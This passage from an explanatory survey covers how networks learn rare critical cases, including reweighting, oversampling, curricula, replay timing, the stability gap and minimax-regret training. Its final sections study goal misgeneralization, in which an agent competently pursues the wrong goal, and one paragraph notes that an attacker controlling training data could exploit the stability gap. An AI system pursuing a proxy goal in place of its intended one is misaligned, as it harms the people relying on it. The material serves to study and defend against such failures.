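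The objection depends on the network fitting all its training data. A large language model that goes through a huge corpus about once never does this, so importance weights should keep much more of their effect. A network that makes many passes over 1,000 child scenes probably will fit all its data.

### Large networks that memorize the exceptions

Larger networks can do worse on a rare group, even when its examples are given more weight. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), networks learned to tell whether people in photographs had blond hair. Few of the blond people were men, so the researchers weighted each group by one over its frequency. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the new images in its worst group. The largest networks misclassified more than 60%, although they made no mistakes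 on the training images and had a lower average error.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the amount of memorizing each solution requires. A large network can use gender as a shortcut for most of the images and memorize the few blond men, which gives it a perfect score in training but doesn't help it classify new images of blond men. A small network can't memorize them all, and the extra weight makes mistakes on them add more to the training loss, so it has to learn to recognize hair color. In simulations, larger networks no longer did worse on the worst group once all groups were the same size or the shortcut was less informative.

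A driving network might take a similar shortcut, braking for a school sign and memorizing the scenes in which a child appeared without one.

In large networks, discarding most of the common examples worked much better than giving the rare ones extra weight. A large network trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group. Critical cases are too rare for this method, though. If only 1,000 of 10 million driving scenes include a child, matching them with 1,000 ordinary scenes leaves 2,000, far too few to learn to drive.

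### The same thousand children

Oversampling repeats examples without adding new ones. If a dataset has only 1,000 scenes with children, and they make up 10% of 10 million training draws, the network trains on each scene about 1,000 times.

Wang and colleagues tested a model that had learned each person's facts from a single, repeated biography. It began its answers correctly 96% of the time with the wording it had trained on, but 15% of the time with new wording. With five differently worded biographies per person, both figures were about 95%, so the training score alone would not have revealed the difference. Gu and colleagues used short versions of facts to get more exposures from the same amount of text. These also add some variety, but variety is harder to produce for a street scene than for text.

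In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found sudden overfitting in language models that have an extra memory table with separate entries for short combinations of tokens. During the first pass through a small corpus, a model's losses on training text and new text fell together. At the start of each later pass, the gap between them widened abruptly, most of all for rare combinations. For pairs of tokens, the gap was roughly proportional to 1/F^0.25, where F is the number of times the pair appeared. A pair that appeared once therefore had a gap about 5.6 times as large as one that appeared 1,000 times.

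A rare combination of tokens appears in the corpus with few of its possible continuations. If it appears with only one, each repetition makes that continuation more probable and all the others less probable. To check that repeating the particular combination caused the damage, Yu and colleagues excluded a random 2% of three-token combinations from the loss during the second pass. The gap for these combinations grew by 0.007, compared with 1.018 when they were included.

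In a model without the table, the gap stayed small, and repetition improved its predictions of continuations it had not seen. That model shares most of its weights between combinations, so what it learns from one can correct its predictions for another. French's remedy of reducing overlap could have the same drawback as the table.

### Braking for nothing

A network trained on too many dangerous scenes will overestimate danger. Raising the share of child scenes in the training data from 0.01% to 10% without a correction multiplies the odds that a well-calibrated network gives to a child by about 1,100. If a certain kind of blurry shape is a child once in 1,000 times, the network would estimate the chance at about 53%, and the car might brake.

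Whether that is too cautious depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Engineers can also keep the training mixture unchanged and lower the predicted probability of danger at which the car brakes. RIFT's setting τ likewise changes the influence of common rules without retraining. Lowering the braking threshold works only if the network has learned to tell dangerous scenes from others.

Bai and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms in two simulations, a spacecraft landing and a walking robot, where harmless moments outnumbered dangerous ones by more than 10,000 to 1. Their system first discards obviously harmless moments, then trains a classifier on the rest, and then adjusts it with the method of Feng and colleagues, using only the runs that ended badly. For the spacecraft, it recognized 99.18% of the dangerous moments and 99.06% of the harmless ones. But the training data had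 12,600 harmless moments for every dangerous one, and at that ratio the system would raise about 118 false alarms for each real danger. For the robot, the same calculation gives about 1,300 false alarms.

All these methods also need a way to find the rare cases. Reweighting by group and group DRO require someone to name the groups before training. Prioritized replay, conditional value at risk and *Replay on Demand* use high or rising loss instead, so they can pick out a danger that nobody listed, if it is in the data. But wrong labels also cause high loss, just as they cause frequent forgetting, so much of the extra practice from these methods may teach the network wrong answers.

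## Changing the order of training and choosing cases by regret

Oversampling trains a network on rare cases more often. Engineers can also keep the amount of training on these cases the same and change only when it takes place.

### Blocked and interleaved training

Psychologists call training on one task at a time "blocked" and training on a mixture "interleaved". An ordinary network needs interleaved training to avoid forgetting earlier tasks. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating and exponentially decaying task signals* (2022) describes such a network, which sorted simple images by one of two rules, depending on the task. After blocked training, it treated the first task's images as if they belonged to the second task.

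People can show the opposite pattern. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018), people learned by trial and error which trees to accept for two gardens. The number of leaves mattered in one garden and the number of branches in the other. People who trained on one garden at a time did better on a later test that switched between the gardens at random. They also paid less attention to the feature that didn't matter.

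*Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* reports a similar advantage with stories. People read 200 stories one sentence at a time and predicted what would happen next. Each story followed one of two patterns, depending on the café in which it began, but nobody told the readers this. A standard model predicted that they would do best with interleaved stories, but they did better with blocks.

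*Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) suggests that brains may separate tasks as they first learn them, so that later learning does not interfere. After blocked training on the trees, brain scans showed largely independent patterns of activity for the two tasks. This separation is similar to French's idea of reducing overlap. A network can also benefit from blocked training if it has a mechanism that assigns different units to different contexts.

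Blocks do not always work better. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* (2024) cites studies in which people learned better from interleaved material, and suggests that these people may have been forgetting in the way networks do. Blocks also seem most useful when the setting, such as the garden or the café, indicates which rule applies, but there is no such cue on a street before a child steps into it.

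### Rules first, exceptions later

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, tested training order on a task much closer to learning rare cases. They asked 207 people to sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. Sorting by one feature, such as wing shape, was right for six bugs and wrong for the other two.

Everyone had 240 trials in five blocks, and exceptions made up a quarter of the total. In one group their share rose from zero in the first block to half in the last. In another it fell from half to zero, and in the third it stayed at a quarter. Rubruck and colleagues then trained one small network on each person's exact sequence of trials. The table gives the share of learners whose answers at the end followed both the rule and the exceptions:

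| Order | People | Networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule first, exceptions later | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Constant mixture | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions first, rule later | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The learners who had exceptions last might have done better only because they had just practised them. To check this, Rubruck and colleagues gave every network another 48 trials with the constant mixture. On the exceptions, the advantage of learning the rule first shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points. The disadvantage of learning the exceptions first disappeared, so a little practice could restore what those networks had lost.

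Rubruck and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to how a network simplifies. It learns the common rule first and nearly stops representing the features that only the exceptions need. Those features then produce little activity and weak gradients, which makes them hard to recover. A later run of exceptions pushes the network more strongly to recover them.

They measured this simplification by the participation ratio,

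(v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

where each v is the variance of the hidden activity along one independent direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along a single direction and 3 if it is spread equally over three. At the end of training it averaged 2.37 with the rule first and 2.27 with the constant mixture, and networks with higher ratios did better on the exceptions.

A second experiment supports part of this account. The curriculum added 5.1 points on the exceptions for networks that had first practised another task with a one-feature rule, but only 1.8 for networks that had practised a rule combining two features. The same difference appeared among 1,027 people. But when Rubruck and colleagues froze the hidden layer, the curriculum still added about 11 points after either kind of practice. The hidden representation may therefore explain why some networks benefit more than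 others, but it can't fully explain why the curriculum works.

The bug task differs greatly from training on scenes with a child in the road. It had only two exceptions, and each appeared about 30 times in 240 trials. If engineers held back all 1,000 child scenes until the last fifth of 10 million training scenes, they would still make up only one in 2,000 scenes in that fifth. Putting them all in the last 10,000 scenes would raise their share to 10%, but would limit training on them to 39 batches.

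### Easy images, hard images and random order

For ordinary image classification, the order of training examples seems to matter little. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) reports experiments on more than 25,000 networks, comparing easy-first, hard-first and random orders. An image counted as difficult if networks trained without it tended to get it wrong. Each network started with part of the data, and a "pacing function" set how quickly the rest was added.

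Wu and colleagues tried 180 pacing functions with each order. With the normal amount of training, none beat ordinary shuffled training by a statistically significant margin. Many looked better when compared with an average shuffled run, but the best of 180 attempts will usually beat an average run. The advantage disappeared when they were compared with the best of many shuffled runs. A random order with a gradually growing data set did as well as the other two orders.

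Easy-first training did help when training time was very short or the data was noisy. On CIFAR-100, it made no difference with 17,600 steps but helped with 1,760 and helped more with 352. When Wu and colleagues scrambled 20% to 80% of the labels, it was clearly better than the alternatives. Hard-first training did not help in either case. The results were similar for larger sets of food photographs.

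Both benefits could make the network worse on rare cases. With 20% and 60% noise, the best pacing functions never used the images with noisy labels. Leaving out difficult images helps when their labels are wrong. But a rare image can also look difficult, because a network trained without it may have few similar images to learn from.

These curricula also change the number of exposures. Suppose a network trains on the easiest fifth of the images for 80% of the time and on everything for the rest. Relative to ordinary training, the exposures per image are

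easy images: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2

other images: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

An easy image therefore gets 21 times as much practice as a hard one. If the child scenes count as hard, this schedule cuts their practice by 80%. Wu and colleagues measured average accuracy, which would hardly reflect the effect on those scenes.

Large language models usually go through most of their pretraining text about once, so the results for short training may apply to them better than those for long training. Wu and colleagues mention GPT-3 and T5 as models trained with curricula, but they cite the uneven mixing ratio, which sets how much text comes from each source rather than when the model sees it. Most of the evidence on order suggests that models retain late material better, as the language models in *Hubble* and the small networks of Gao and colleagues did. However, moving one rare topic to the end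 of training may worsen retention of another.

### Repeating cycles and timed replay

In 2024 Yanlai Yang and colleagues fine-tuned language models on a series of documents, one after another, and then repeated the series in the same order. As expected, a model's loss on a document rose while it trained on the next ones, but the loss fell again before the model returned to that document. The researchers called this anticipatory recovery and found that it was stronger in larger models.

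The interference formula allows for this effect, since training on one document lowers the loss on another if both require similar changes in the weights. In a repeating cycle, the weights may also come to follow a loop that takes them back near their earlier positions. This recovery would be of limited use for safety because it depends on where the network is in the cycle, and a child can step into the road at any time.

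Engineers who have stored some old examples can choose when to replay them. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a schedule from research on human memory, in which people review material after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 days. The idea goes back to Ebbinghaus, who found that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly.

A network has no days, and training steps are a poor substitute because some change the weights much more than others. FOREVER therefore measures time by the distance the weights have travelled:

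distance after t steps = Σ ‖wᵢ − wᵢ₋₁‖, for i = 1 to t

Here ‖wᵢ − wᵢ₋₁‖ is the length of step i. The distance covered in the first 24 steps counts as one "day", and replay starts when the total distance reaches 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 days. If the first 24 steps each have a length of 0.01, a day is 0.24. If the steps then shrink to 0.005, the second day takes 48 steps, so the second replay comes after 72 steps in total, rather than the 48 it would have taken at the original step length.

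During replay, FOREVER also adds a penalty like that of elastic weight consolidation, but treats all weights as equally important and strengthens the penalty when recent steps have been large.

Feng and colleagues tested a language model with 600 million parameters on three series of text tasks. The final scores, averaged over all tasks in the three series, were 54.8 with replay at fixed intervals, 60.3 with an earlier method based on Ebbinghaus's work, and 61.5 with FOREVER. Training on all the tasks together gave 67.8. FOREVER also scored higher than the earlier method with an 8-billion-parameter model, by 50.6 to 49.0 on one series.

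FOREVER also adds the penalty, so better timing probably accounts for only part of the difference between it and fixed-interval replay. Timing also can't help with a case that is missing from the stored examples. FOREVER kept 2% of each task's 1,000 examples, or 20. If a kind of case makes up 1% of a task, a random set of 20 has about an 82% chance of leaving it out.

### Forgetting while the old data are still there

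Even replaying all the old data does not prevent every loss. Researchers used to test networks mainly at the end of each new task. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022), De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars tested them throughout training and found that performance on old tasks dropped sharply just after a new task began, then recovered. This drop, which they named the stability gap, occurred with several kinds of replay and with methods that protect important weights, and it was larger when the tasks were less alike.

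More replay does not remove the stability gap. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, found the gap even when the network kept training on all the old data. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites evidence of a similar drop in performance during the continued pretraining of language models, and of a gap even when successive tasks are drawn from the same distribution.

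A network with only two weights, x and y, can show how this happens. Suppose it does the old task perfectly whenever the weights are equal, while the new task requires both to be 1:

L_old = (x − y)²/2

L_new = [9 × (x − 1)² + (y − 1)²]/2

Both weights start at 0, and training minimizes the average of the two losses. Moving both weights from 0 to 1 together would keep the old task's loss at 0. But at the start, the new task's gradient is nine times as large for x as for y, and the old task's gradient is zero because its loss is already zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (0.45, 0.05) and raises the old loss from 0 to 0.08. The old loss peaks at about 0.18 after three steps, then falls back towards zero as both weights approach 1.

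Real networks can have such a path too. In the lecture *Forgetting in Brains and Machines*, van de Ven (2026) showed that a network could have moved in a straight line from its weights before learning a new task to its weights afterward without forgetting anything along the way. Gradient descent took a different route. He concluded that avoiding the gap requires changing how training moves the weights, not only which data it uses.

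Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same gap in agents. They made three versions of Cart-Pole, and three of a similar balancing task, by transforming the numbers that describe the state:

agent's input = (T × state, label of the task)

The matrix T rotates or reflects the state without losing information, so the physics and the rewards stay the same. The agents learned one version, then two together, then all three. Each update used equal amounts of experience from every version introduced so far, and the researchers tested the agents as often as every 15 steps.

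All four learning algorithms, each run 50 times, performed substantially worse on an earlier version after at least one switch, then recovered partly or fully. Performance stayed high along the straight line between the weights before and after learning for two of the algorithms, but dropped along it for the other two, including a DQN. So van de Ven's straight path for avoiding the drop does not always exist, though a curved one might.

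It is not yet clear whether people have a stability gap. Rijksuniversiteit Groningen's news article *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026) describes how researchers in Groningen and Leuven began studying this question. Its example is a student who starts Spanish while still taking French lessons. Van de Ven's lecture outlines a suitable experiment, in which people learn one task, then practise it together with a second, and take tests on the first throughout.

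Van de Ven points out that a temporary drop in performance is a problem when worst-case performance matters, and that an attacker who controls the training data could exploit it. A car that keeps learning on the road could stop braking for children for a while, even if it later recovered. As with the agent in Pong, freezing the weights helps only if it isn't done during the drop. Recovery may also be slower for rare cases. If half of each batch of 256 scenes is old data, and one old scene in 10,000 includes a child, such a scene appears about once every 78 batches. Pusch and colleagues measured performance on whole tasks, so they did not test this.

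### Choosing mazes by regret

The schedules above follow a plan or the movement of the weights, but training can also favour the situations in which an agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, with rare cases at frequencies from one in ten to one in 100,000.

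In one of their tasks, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. When it is there, a mouse that goes to the corner does as well as one that goes to the cheese. Their performance differs only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. If such mazes are rare in training, the agent may learn to find its way skilfully to the corner and ignore the cheese. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

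Regret is the difference between the best possible result and the agent's own. For a policy π in a maze θ,

regret(π, θ) = V_best(θ) − V(π, θ)

where V is the expected total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has a regret close to 1 if it could have reached the cheese quickly. If a wall seals off the cheese, even the best mouse gets nothing, so the regret is 0. This distinction is useful in training. A method that concentrated on the lowest rewards would waste its time on impossible mazes, much as group DRO can get stuck on a group of mislabelled examples.

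### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem is about ordinary training, which samples mazes at random and tries to maximize the average reward. Let α be the share of telling mazes in training. Let ε be the optimization error, meaning how far below the best possible average the training may stop. If

α ≤ ε

then some policy pursues the wrong goal perfectly and still counts as good enough. By the same arithmetic as the bound on average loss, its average reward falls short by at most α.

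The telling mazes may become common after training. If their share rises to β, and pursuing the wrong goal can cause a shortfall of more than C in each of them, the policy's average shortfall can exceed β × C. With α = 0.0001, ε = 0.001, β = 1 and C = 0.9, a mouse could pass training with an average shortfall of at most 0.0001 and then fall short by more than 0.9 in every maze. The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but it doesn't show that training will produce one.

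The second theorem is about a different aim, minimax regret:

minimize over policies π: max over mazes θ of regret(π, θ)

The agent can observe the whole maze, so in principle one policy could do the best possible thing in each, and the lowest worst-case regret is zero. Training that gets within ε of this minimum must therefore produce a policy with

regret(π, θ) ≤ ε for every maze θ

This holds no matter how rare a maze was in training or how common it becomes later. The mouse that ignores the cheese has a worst-case regret above 0.9, so it fails this test by a wide margin.

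The approach resembles Christiano's adversarial training. The adversary is a program that searches for the mazes with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those mazes. The guarantee assumes a perfect adversary, but it weakens only in proportion to how far the adversary falls short.

### How rare the telling mazes can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried three tasks: the cheese in the corner, a version in which the cheese usually sits on a dish, and a harder one in which the mouse collects keys to open chests. In the third task, training mazes usually have few keys and many chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. Mazes with ten keys and three chests reveal whether an agent has learned to value keys for their own sake, because such an agent wastes time collecting keys it doesn't need.

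They compared random sampling with two adversaries. The simpler one keeps a store of mazes with high regret and reuses them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to them. Each adversary used either the exact regret, calculated by solving the maze, or an estimate. The table compares random sampling with ACCEL using exact regret:

| Telling mazes in the underlying mixture | Random sampling | ACCEL with exact regret |
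| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Wrong goal | Wrong goal with the standard changes |
| 0.001% to 0.1% | Wrong goal | Right goal |
| 1% | Right goal only with the dish | Right goal |
| About 10% | Right goal in all three tasks | Right goal |

So an agent trained with random sampling could learn to do everything else and still neglect the rare telling mazes, even when these were hundreds of times as common as the child in the road. In the dish task, training for much longer made the agent only slightly more robust.

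The regret-based methods worked by making the telling mazes more common in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order. With the cheese in the corner, all of them led to the right goal when telling mazes made up 1% of the original mixture, and some did so at lower shares. But every method except ACCEL with exact regret failed at some share above zero in at least one task. The simpler adversary can't reuse a telling maze until random sampling has produced one, and ACCEL's standard changes never turn an ordinary maze into a telling one. When the researchers allowed changes that could, ACCEL was able to prevent the failure even with no telling mazes in the original mixture.

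The other weak point is the estimate of regret:

estimated regret = highest reward so far in this maze − current average reward

If the mouse has never found the cheese in a maze, both terms and the estimate are zero, even though the true regret may be close to 1. The adversary therefore does not favor that maze. In the task with keys and chests, agents rarely did well by chance in the revealing mazes, and ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling. The exact calculation avoids the problem, but it requires a program that can already solve the task, and nobody has one for city driving.

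The method also assumes that the agent can train on the cases the adversary finds. This may be realistic for dangers that the simulator can represent, since a carmaker can put a simulated child into almost any street. But if the simulator has no electric scooters, the adversary cannot find cases that involve them, however high the agent's regret would be.

Finally, the reward has to be correct in the telling cases. In the maze, the mouse gets its reward for reaching the cheese, wherever the cheese is. But designers of a driving agent may have checked the reward much less carefully for a child running after a ball than for ordinary traffic. If the reward counts progress and collisions with other vehicles but not hitting the child, driving on has no regret, and the adversary won't choose the scene for training.
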